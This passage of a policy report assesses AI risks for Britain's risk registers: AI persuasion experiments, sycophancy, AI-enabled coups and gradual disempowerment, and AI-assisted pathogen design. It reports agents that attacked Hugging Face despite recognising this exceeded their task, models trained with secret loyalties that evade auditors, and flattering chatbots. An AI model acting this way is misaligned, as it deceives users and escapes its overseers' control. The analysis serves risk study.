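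The argument about demand works well for everyday political falsehoods but less well in an emergency, when millions of people suddenly want information and reliable sources have little to offer. A faked recording of a minister ordering an evacuation would reach a large audience within minutes. Fabricated content that would otherwise be a nuisance could become a national emergency if people had to act before anyone could check it.

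An election has a similar deadline. The UK government's *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials* advises returning officers, who run elections locally, to contact the Electoral Commission and the police if they learn of a deepfake (a realistic fake recording or image) of a candidate. That procedure is useful a week before the vote but may be too slow on the morning of polling day.

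### Persuasive conversation

Unlike a fake video, which shows everyone the same thing, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, to test how much difference this makes.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with the control group.

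| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | about three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | about eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | about eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
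| AI systems | several models | a prompt to persuade with information | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best could win £1,000. For coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still did not improve by a statistically significant amount, and AI kept a lead of 4.1 points. Among people who had disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various human groups.

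AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the effect, because the limited version also differed in other ways, such as how long people had to think between messages.

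The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give away real money, rather than just change their opinions in a survey. Participants talked to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

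A larger study a year earlier, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others, using 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. These gains are relative, so a 51% increase would turn a shift of 8 points into one of about 12. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less, so a group without the largest model could still build a very persuasive one.

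The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion also systematically reduced accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Someone who trains a model only to persuade would therefore have little reason to keep it accurate.

### How far persuasion reaches

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

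A shift of 1.9 points is small, but it is surprising that one short conversation had any measurable effect after so long. That persistence also makes it less likely that participants had just told the researchers what they wanted to hear. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add up to a larger effect.

Persuaders also have to get people's attention. If a campaign held such conversations with 1% of voters and moved each by 13 points, average opinion across the electorate would shift by only 0.13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness, and that conversations this long are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. People who would never sign up for such a study may also respond differently.

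The new results therefore weaken the sceptics' argument that AI would add little because skilled people are already as persuasive as anyone can be. But the experiments can't refute the sceptics' argument about demand, because the researchers supplied the audience.

Ordinary chatbots may weaken that argument more. Hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to them each week, sometimes about politics. A popular assistant that leaned towards one side would already have the attention that a campaign's chatbot has to compete for.

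Persuasion is most likely to cause a national crisis where a small shift crosses a threshold, as in a close referendum or a vaccination campaign that needs nearly everyone to take part to stop an outbreak. But both sides could use AI. Health agencies, for example, could use it to answer people's worries about a vaccine. The effects might then largely cancel out, unless one side had much better systems or far fewer scruples about accuracy.

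### Systems that err or flatter

AI can also mislead people when nobody is trying to persuade them. Language models make mistakes. They can also learn to flatter users, because developers train them partly on people's ratings and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it excessively flattering.

AI systems could damage public knowledge through errors and flattery. If millions of people ask the same system about a new disease and it gets the answer wrong, they could all make the same mistake. If the system flatters them, each could become more confident in a different belief, which would make it harder for people to agree.

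People may not notice either problem. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These results come from conversations in which the persuader had been told to change someone's mind, so they don't show how often ordinary answers mislead people. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. People who switched from a poor news source to one of the more accurate models might end up better informed.

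Reliance on AI would become dangerous on a national scale if the people who normally catch errors depended on the same systems as everyone else. Journalists, doctors and government scientists make different mistakes, so one can often correct another. Early in a pandemic, with little published evidence about the new disease, they might all consult the same few AI models and receive the same wrong answer. A government could then lose weeks of response time before anyone with independent data noticed the error.

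### Doubt about genuine evidence

Once people know that AI can fake a recording, a politician caught on a real one can claim it was faked. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend, and it exists even if nobody makes a fake.

There is evidence of declining trust in Britain, but AI can't have caused most of it. The UK government's chapter on disinformation reports that the share of people who trust the news fell from 51% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so nearly all of this fall came before AI-generated text was common. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, describes growing uncertainty about what to trust and includes AI among the technologies reshaping how people get information. The charity also campaigns for changes to the system, and its account assesses the situation without measuring AI's effect.

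Lower trust can be useful when it leads people to doubt unreliable sources or check claims before believing them. It is dangerous when the doubt is indiscriminate or selective, and people reject genuine evidence they dislike while still accepting false claims that suit them. Knowing that AI wrote a message may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

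The catastrophic version would be an election result that the country couldn't settle. British general elections use paper ballots, which officials can recount, but a recount ends the dispute only if the losing side trusts the people doing it. If millions of voters also rejected the courts' findings and genuine recordings of the count, further evidence wouldn't persuade them. A government whose authority they didn't accept would struggle to handle any other emergency.

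AI could contribute to such a collapse, but it would hardly be the only cause. International IDEA's *Resisting Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* links foreign manipulation to democratic decline in Georgia, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. The tactics it describes include disinformation, attacks on institutions and restrictions on civic groups. When these happen together, it is hard to tell how much damage the disinformation did. Four cases also can't show how often foreign governments try to manipulate opinion and fail.

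### The chapter on disinformation

British officials treat the gradual form of this threat as a chronic risk, so it has no published score. The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis distinguishes disinformation, which people spread to deceive, from misinformation, which they spread by mistake. It attributes the growth of both partly to the move from newspapers and television to social media, where algorithms favour attention-grabbing posts over accurate ones.

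The chapter gives some examples of how false information could worsen an emergency. False claims about an animal disease could help it spread, and mistrust of experts could lead fewer people to get vaccinated. The government also links disinformation to problems with flood response, because people who distrust the authorities are harder to help.

The government cites a 2022 review that found health misinformation in more than half of vaccine-related social media posts. The objection that Simon and his colleagues raised applies here, because a count of posts doesn't show how many people read them, let alone how many refused a vaccine as a result. The government is more cautious about the future. It thinks disinformation could drive people away from democratic processes, but also that people might return to established news organisations or become better at judging what they read.

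In the chapter, the government describes AI mainly as a tool for making convincing falsehoods, such as deepfakes. It doesn't discuss chatbots that persuade people in conversation, or people's reliance on AI systems for information. The measures it lists fit this narrower view, and include a legal duty on companies to remove illegal false content, a taskforce against interference in democracy, and funding for the BBC World Service. Removing illegal posts would do nothing about a private conversation in which a chatbot gave someone 37 claims, most of them lawful and some of them wrong.

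### The democratic-interference entry

In July 2026, the UK government added interference in the democratic process to the acute risks in the National Risk Register. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the entry covers attacks on election infrastructure, harassment of candidates or voters, and the theft and leaking of sensitive information about a party or prominent person. It also covers "deterioration of the online information space" and any foreign involvement in these activities.

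The entry covers a collection of possible events rather than a single scenario, and it is broader than AI. The Cabinet Office announced it a week after the government had proposed tougher checks on company donations and a cap on overseas donations, which address money rather than false content.

In its guide to the register, the UK government doesn't show where the new entry on democratic interference falls on the grid. Infosecurity Magazine reports a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact for each of the new cyber attacks on data, water and police systems, but gives no scores for democratic interference. The scores for those attacks can't be used to estimate it, because an attack on an election does a different kind of harm.

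Under the scoring rules, officials would assess interference over two years if they treated it as a malicious risk. A window starting in July 2026 would close in July 2028, but the next general election doesn't have to be held until August 2029. Unless the government calls an early election within the window, the assessment would leave out interference in a general election, the most damaging version of the risk. It would still cover local elections, as well as harassment and leaks, which can happen at any time.

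Another difficulty is that the impact score depends on how its seven dimensions are combined. A disputed election might injure nobody and do little immediate damage to the economy. Its main effects would be on public behaviour, security and the country's international standing. It could still score highly if the overall score is based on the most severe consequences, but averaging all the dimensions would make it look much milder.

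### A single attack or a slow decline

An attack on an election has a date, a target and people whose job is to respond. Officials can rehearse for a leak of stolen emails or a failure of the electoral roll, and judge afterwards how well they coped. A long decline in trust has no specific event to rehearse for or review, and no single department can restore people's confidence in evidence within a week.

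The reference to a deteriorating information space does not fit clearly into either. Deterioration sounds gradual, yet the entry belongs to a list of events that need an emergency response. Officials might mean a sudden worsening around an election, much as in 2019 they scored a surge in organised crime.

The slow decline also affects how much harm an attack can do. A forged document might dominate the news for a few days in a country where most people trust the courts and the electoral authorities, but it could leave an election result in dispute for months where they don't. Officials who estimate the impact of an attack therefore have to assume some level of public trust, and an estimate that was right in 2026 could be far too low a few years later if trust has fallen.

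Attacks can in turn worsen the decline. The Folke Bernadotte Academy, a Swedish government agency that works on peace and security, argues that attackers aim to weaken confidence in institutions as well as to sway particular votes. If so, an attack that changed no votes could still achieve one of the attacker's aims. Ten such attacks over ten years might each receive a low impact score, even if together they left a country unable to agree on who had won an election.

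## Concentration of power through AI

If people can't agree on who won an election, they will struggle to remove a leader who lost it. AI could also weaken other checks on power. Owners and rulers have always needed many people to do their work, pay taxes and carry out orders, and those people could bargain or refuse. AI systems that replaced them would remove that check. An AI-assisted takeover of a country is still hypothetical, but five American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power.

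Power could become concentrated in three ways:

- **Market dominance:** a few companies control the chips, models or services that everyone else depends on.
- **Rule by a small group:** a few people take over a country's government, or make themselves impossible to remove from it.
- **Dominance by one state:** one country gains such a large and lasting lead that the others can't resist it.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. High prices for cloud computing are a nuisance by comparison. The two also need different defences, because a competition regulator can make it easier for customers to leave a cloud company but can't do much about a disloyal army.

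### Why rulers need other people

A dictator facing mass protests needs police to make arrests, officials to run the prisons and soldiers who won't change sides. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence is a large part of why governments serve their populations at all. States needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

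The main evidence offered for what happens when governments depend less on their citizens comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue more than on taxes. These governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and they have less need to listen to everyone else. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, perhaps because its institutions were already strong and it still taxes its citizens. But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police and army, and AI could remove that check by doing their work.

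Replacing people with AI also makes it easier to act in secret. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Someone who needs that many helpers has to convince them that the work is acceptable. If each member of a plot had an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a plot with 1,000 members would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of staying secret, while one with ten members and a large AI workforce would have about a 90% chance.

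### Who controls the computing power

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, so the owners of those chips can influence who develops AI and on what terms. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power that chipmakers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Chips that Google designed itself provide about three-quarters of its capacity, while the other four companies rely mainly on chips from Nvidia.

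Some of the leading developers own very few chips. The table shows the estimated computing power available to five leading developers in December 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The information on suppliers comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. One unit equals the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main source |
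|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | mostly its own |

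A newcomer would find it hard to catch up with the leading AI developers. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. However, no developer was far ahead of all the others. The ranges for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's computing power overlap so much that either could have had more.

Several of these companies also depend on their rivals. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, and Epoch AI reports that both now rent some from SpaceX. This makes it harder for any one company to dominate, because a supplier could cut it off. It also means the US government could influence much of the world's AI by pressuring a few companies. The figures probably understate China's position, since Epoch AI doesn't include smuggled chips in its estimates for Chinese companies.

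So far, control of computing power has not given anyone control of the world economy. No company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to Hadshar, and no country earns more than a quarter.

### AI-enabled coups

Hadshar made a more detailed case with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a small group could use AI to seize power with very little human help, even in an established democracy. They focus on three risk factors: AI loyal to a leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

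Armed forces might train autonomous weapons to obey the head of state even when the orders are illegal. If a president who had lost an election ordered drones trained this way to surround parliament, they would carry out the order, whereas some soldiers might refuse.

A secret loyalty would be harder to notice. Someone at an AI company could train a system to behave normally while serving that person's interests. If the company used the system to help build later models, the system might pass the loyalty on to them. The government could then buy several generations of these models for its army without knowing about the loyalty.

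Exclusive access makes both problems worse, because outside auditors with weaker AI might fail to detect a hidden loyalty. A group with far better AI than everyone else might also out-plan its opponents or hack into many military systems at once.

Hadshar acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups and that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship, which gives some reason for doubt. But this record comes from a time when plotters needed many helpers, and even then a few battalions sometimes took power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. A successful coup would still give the plotters control of only one country, which is far from control of the world.

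AI systems might not refuse an illegal order as a conscientious soldier would. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and still carried it out. This is only indirect evidence, because they weren't working for someone trying to seize power. Soldiers have also often obeyed illegal orders, so developers might be able to train AI systems to respect the law more reliably than soldiers do.

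The risk therefore depends heavily on who decides what the systems learn and who can check it. Hadshar considers audits and better security inside AI companies fairly practical ways to prevent secret loyalties, but warns that people in authority might remove these safeguards once they became inconvenient.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger, in which nobody seizes anything and most people still lose their influence. They call it gradual disempowerment.

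People now steer the economy and the state deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because companies and governments need them. Companies have to attract workers and customers, who are largely the same people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

If AI took over most paid work, wages would fall and households would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what households want. The government would get more of its revenue from AI profits and less from workers, so it would lose less by ignoring workers. Companies that profited from automation could use some of the money to influence laws and public opinion in its favour. Any firm or country that held back from automating could lose out to those that didn't, even if most people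 wanted everyone to stop.

In the milder version, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little say over what happens. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of influence on this scale an existential catastrophe, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't be enough, because the owners would face the same competitive pressures.

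Control might end up with a few owners, with the AI systems themselves, or with no one in particular, so the outcome might not look like concentration of power in the usual sense. In all three cases, most people would no longer have a meaningful say.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. In that account, each change strengthens the next, and society slides towards disaster with little opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, as customers do when a rumour starts a run on a bank. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs might strike or form political movements before it had replaced many of them. He calls an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity".

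The objection is strongest for the early stages, when companies still need workers and governments still need their taxes. It is weaker for later stages, when Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have lost the bargaining power that makes resistance effective. They also think AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grow. Neither side has direct evidence, since no country has automated most of its work.

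The disagreement affects how a register could treat the risk. A slow loss of influence would probably count as chronic, while a general strike or an uprising against automation would be an acute event whose consequences planners already know how to assess.

### One country far ahead

A country could also become dominant by growing much faster than the rest of the world, which Hadshar calls outgrowing the world. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output, so its economy is one-third the size of all the others combined. If it grows at a yearly rate *g* and the others grow at *r*, the ratio between them after *n* years is:

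(1/3) × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*))^*n*

A country with 99% of world output would produce 99 times as much as all other countries combined. If the others grew by 3% a year, a country growing by 10% a year would take about 87 years to reach that level. At 30% it would take about 24 years, and if its economy doubled every year, about nine. It could become dominant well before then. At 30% growth, it would have half of world output in less than five years.

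Large economies have rarely sustained even 10% growth for long, so this scenario depends on AI changing the economy more than any earlier technology did. It also assumes that other countries don't copy the technology or use force to stop the leader, though they would have strong reasons to try both.

### The case that AI will spread power

AI may spread too widely for anyone to monopolise it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models. With a lag that short, a company that abused its lead would soon face competitors with similar technology.

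How reassuring this is depends on how fast AI improves. If a measure of AI ability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader's AI twice as capable as a rival's. If AI began to automate its own development and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would make it 16 times as capable.

A downloaded model also needs chips to run on. If OpenAI and a university with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s ran the same model, OpenAI could run over 1,700 times as many copies. Open models spread power to criminals and terrorists too, and the experts in the Australian survey considered misuse of these models a serious threat in its own right.

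The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be less disruptive for a different reason. They argue that organisations adopt it slowly and that institutions adapt along the way. Before a hospital can hand its diagnoses to a new model, for example, it has to test the model, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. If most of the economy changes at that speed, voters and legislators will have years to respond.

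This is a good reason to doubt a rapid economic takeover, but a weaker reason to doubt a coup. Plotters wouldn't need AI throughout the economy, only in the parts of the army and police that could stop them.

Even moderate concentration of power could be dangerous when combined with other harms. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, and still finds it plausible that harms from AI could build on one another and cause a catastrophe. For instance, mass unemployment could weaken strikes while surveillance helped the police identify protesters. Bales doesn't claim that this is likely, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help.

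### The British view: competition and suppliers

The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis covers a small part of this threat, mainly as a problem of competition and dependence on suppliers. In the chapter on global technology companies, it warns of higher prices, less innovation and customers who find it hard to switch. Its main example is cloud computing, where two companies controlled 70–90% of the British market in 2023. It also warns that a cyber attack could do more damage when so many services depend on a few companies.

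Most of the measures in the chapter fit this view of the problem. A 2024 law gives the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over the largest digital companies, and the Authority has investigated the cloud market. The measures also include the government's ambition for Britain to have its first trillion-dollar technology company by 2035. Such a company might make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers, but it would itself be very powerful.

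Officials do sometimes consider political power. They suggest that dominant companies could threaten to leave a country unless its government agreed to low taxes and less regulation, and that technology companies may influence governments and international institutions. In both cases, the government is the potential victim. Likewise, they define "state threats" as hostile actions by foreign governments, and mention that people linked to such states could use AI for surveillance.

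None of the 26 chronic risks covers a British government, or a group within it, using AI to free itself from democratic control. The AI chapter comes closest to describing gradual disempowerment when it warns that automation could reduce income tax revenue. The government treats this as a problem for the public finances, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it would also leave taxpayers with less bargaining power.

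### Why a government may not list itself

An innocent explanation for this omission is that the register is meant for emergency planners such as fire brigades, which can't plan for an abuse of power by ministers. Guarding against such abuse is the job of Parliament, the courts, voters and the press.

The assessment process would also make such an entry very hard to write. The department that owned the risk would have to judge the attacker's intent, so a civil servant might have to estimate the chance that a minister was planning to break the law. And the department in charge of the response might take orders from the plotters.

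Naming an ally would also be diplomatically awkward. All five developers in the table belong to American companies, so an entry on dominance by one state would point to the United States as well as China. Britain depends on the United States for both defence and AI, and publishing a score for American dominance could damage that relationship. Officials might still have assessed the risk privately.

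A government may also want some of the capabilities that would make it dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have an incentive to adopt AI because, if they can control it, it won't take bribes or defy them out of personal conviction. A minister could reasonably welcome such a system as more efficient and less corrupt, and overlook that officials who can refuse orders protect against bad ministers.

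Even an honest assessment might not rank a coup highly. Coups are so rare in mature democracies that officials could reasonably give one the lowest likelihood score, or decide that it didn't meet the threshold for inclusion. A bloodless takeover might also cause few deaths and little immediate economic damage.

Officials could avoid part of the difficulty by describing a weakness without naming who might exploit it. An entry might cover anyone taking control of automated police or military systems without lawful authority, whether a foreign hacker, a company insider or a politician. Planners could then rehearse shutting the systems down and decide in advance who could order a shutdown.

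This wouldn't cover a leader who used lawful powers to weaken the courts and Parliament step by step. A body that ministers don't control, such as a parliamentary committee or an independent auditor, would have to assess that risk. The House of Lords committee on extreme risks did related work in 2021. But such a body would need access to the government's AI systems and their instructions to check them for hidden or personal loyalties, and ministers could refuse that access.

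## AI-enabled pathogen design

Starting an epidemic takes far fewer people than staging a coup, because a contagious disease spreads by itself, while a coup requires control of an army or a police force. AI could make such an attack more likely by helping people with little training, or more deadly by helping experts design a new pathogen. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who used AI models from mid-2025 were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices who used only the internet. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

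### Two routes to a dangerous pathogen

Chat models answer questions in ordinary language. They can explain a scientific paper or suggest why an experiment failed, which a beginner would otherwise need a trained colleague to do. The main worry is that they could help more people make dangerous biological agents that experts already know how to make.

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that proposes designs for proteins, genomes or other biological structures. A novice would struggle to use one, since someone still has to judge, make and test the designs. But a skilled team might use one to create an agent with properties that no natural pathogen has. Design tools may therefore add few new attackers but increase the harm that the most capable attackers could do.

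Scientists have already used these tools to make working viruses. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in August 2026 that AI had helped write complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, but RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) presents the result as a warning sign. The result is still a long way from a human epidemic. Expert teams did the work, and they could check quickly and safely whether each virus killed bacteria. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a new virus would spread between people.

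The same technology also helps defend against pathogens. The UK government reports that a team at the University of Cambridge developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, intended to protect against whole families of viruses. Tight restrictions on design tools could slow such work.

An AI agent might eventually combine the two routes by running a design tool for someone who couldn't use it alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is so far no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

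### From intent to outbreak

An attacker has to get through several stages, and AI is more useful at some of them than at others.

| Stage | Where AI may help | What still limits an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | probably little | very few people want to cause an epidemic |
| Planning | explaining published science, organising the work | mistakes that a novice can't recognise |
| Design (new agents only) | proposing biological structures | proposals that fail when someone tests them |
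| Materials and equipment | general planning | cost, legal controls and suppliers' checks |
| Laboratory work | working out why an experiment failed | practical skill, time and suitable facilities |
| Release and spread | general planning | unpredictable results, and the public health response |

Physical work can remain a serious obstacle even as AI makes a successful attack much more likely. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting through each of four stages: planning, design, laboratory work and release, the chance of getting through all four would be 1 in 10,000. If AI made success certain in planning and design but didn't help with the other two stages, the chance would rise a hundredfold, to 1 in 100. Physical work would still stop 99 out of 100 attempts.

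CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, notes in a workshop summary that armies and terrorists have almost never used biological agents, and that specialists have a "clearer sense of risk and danger than of extant threat". It is hard to tell from this record why attacks are rare. Better technical help from AI will change little if hardly anyone wants to carry out an attack, but it could change a great deal if the people who want to can't.

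### A trial with 153 novices

AI models do well on written biology tests, but these tests can't show whether a beginner could follow the models' advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

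The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus common in research. Participants received safety training and a description of each goal but no protocol, and they had to work out which supplies they needed. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions.

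The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completion rate that outside forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

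The groups differed by one person on the core sequence. AI may have helped with growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks. The difference on that task was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session, although the AI group as a whole succeeded about six days sooner. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. They hadn't planned this analysis before seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

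The trial was too small to rule out a useful gain. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. Far fewer people finished than they had planned, and with only nine successes, a few more or fewer could have changed the result.

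The trial also differed from a real attempt. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, have more training or be better at getting useful answers from AI. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, which is what the British register would need.

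### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The low success rate seemed to support the view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing experiments. If so, better chat models might not help novices much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) challenged this interpretation by re-examining the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

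One step in the DNA task, choosing the right components from a list, requires no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct components but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that many people failed at the lab work. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong components and then used them. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked. If the other 27 were bound to fail whatever their skill, the success rate for the lab work was about 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

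The models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also found that the older models did much worse on badly written questions, the kind a novice is likely to ask. These findings give good reason to expect newer models to help more, but they don't measure that help. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work than the rest.

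Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They draw on their own years in laboratories rather than a new trial. Their paper also isn't fully independent of the reanalysis, since both come from the non-profit SecureBio and share an author.

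Automation could also weaken the practical barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. The laboratory's demonstrations covered only DNA and RNA, not living cells, and didn't test whether a novice could do anything dangerous with the system.

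Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. In another February study, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues examined whether AI helps novices with biology tasks on a computer, but computer-based studies can't establish how much practical skill matters.

### What developers test for

AI companies set their own thresholds for biological danger, and these broadly separate help with known threats from help with new ones. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined a "High" level for models that could help novices create known biological threats. Its "Critical" level included models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic has a separate threshold, CB-2, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

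In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It also wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because a model could save a capable team a lot of time without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. But Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the assessment and sells the model, so outside checks matter a great deal.

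These thresholds can't replace a score in a risk register, because a company's tests measure only part of what attackers can do and don't measure their intent. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between such evaluations and an estimate of real-world risk. Closing that gap requires judging how many people would try an attack and how often they would succeed.

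### Forecasting a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate that risk. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong tournament records on how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would be in 2028.

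The median expert put the chance at 0.3% for that year. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming that, by early 2026, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments. The forecasters gave similar answers.

The experts also considered safeguards, this time assuming that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a known human virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models private and made the safety features hard to bypass, and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders.

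The table converts these annual figures to the British likelihood bands using the formula given earlier, over two years for a deliberate attack and five years for an accident.

| Scenario | One year | Two years | Score | Five years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
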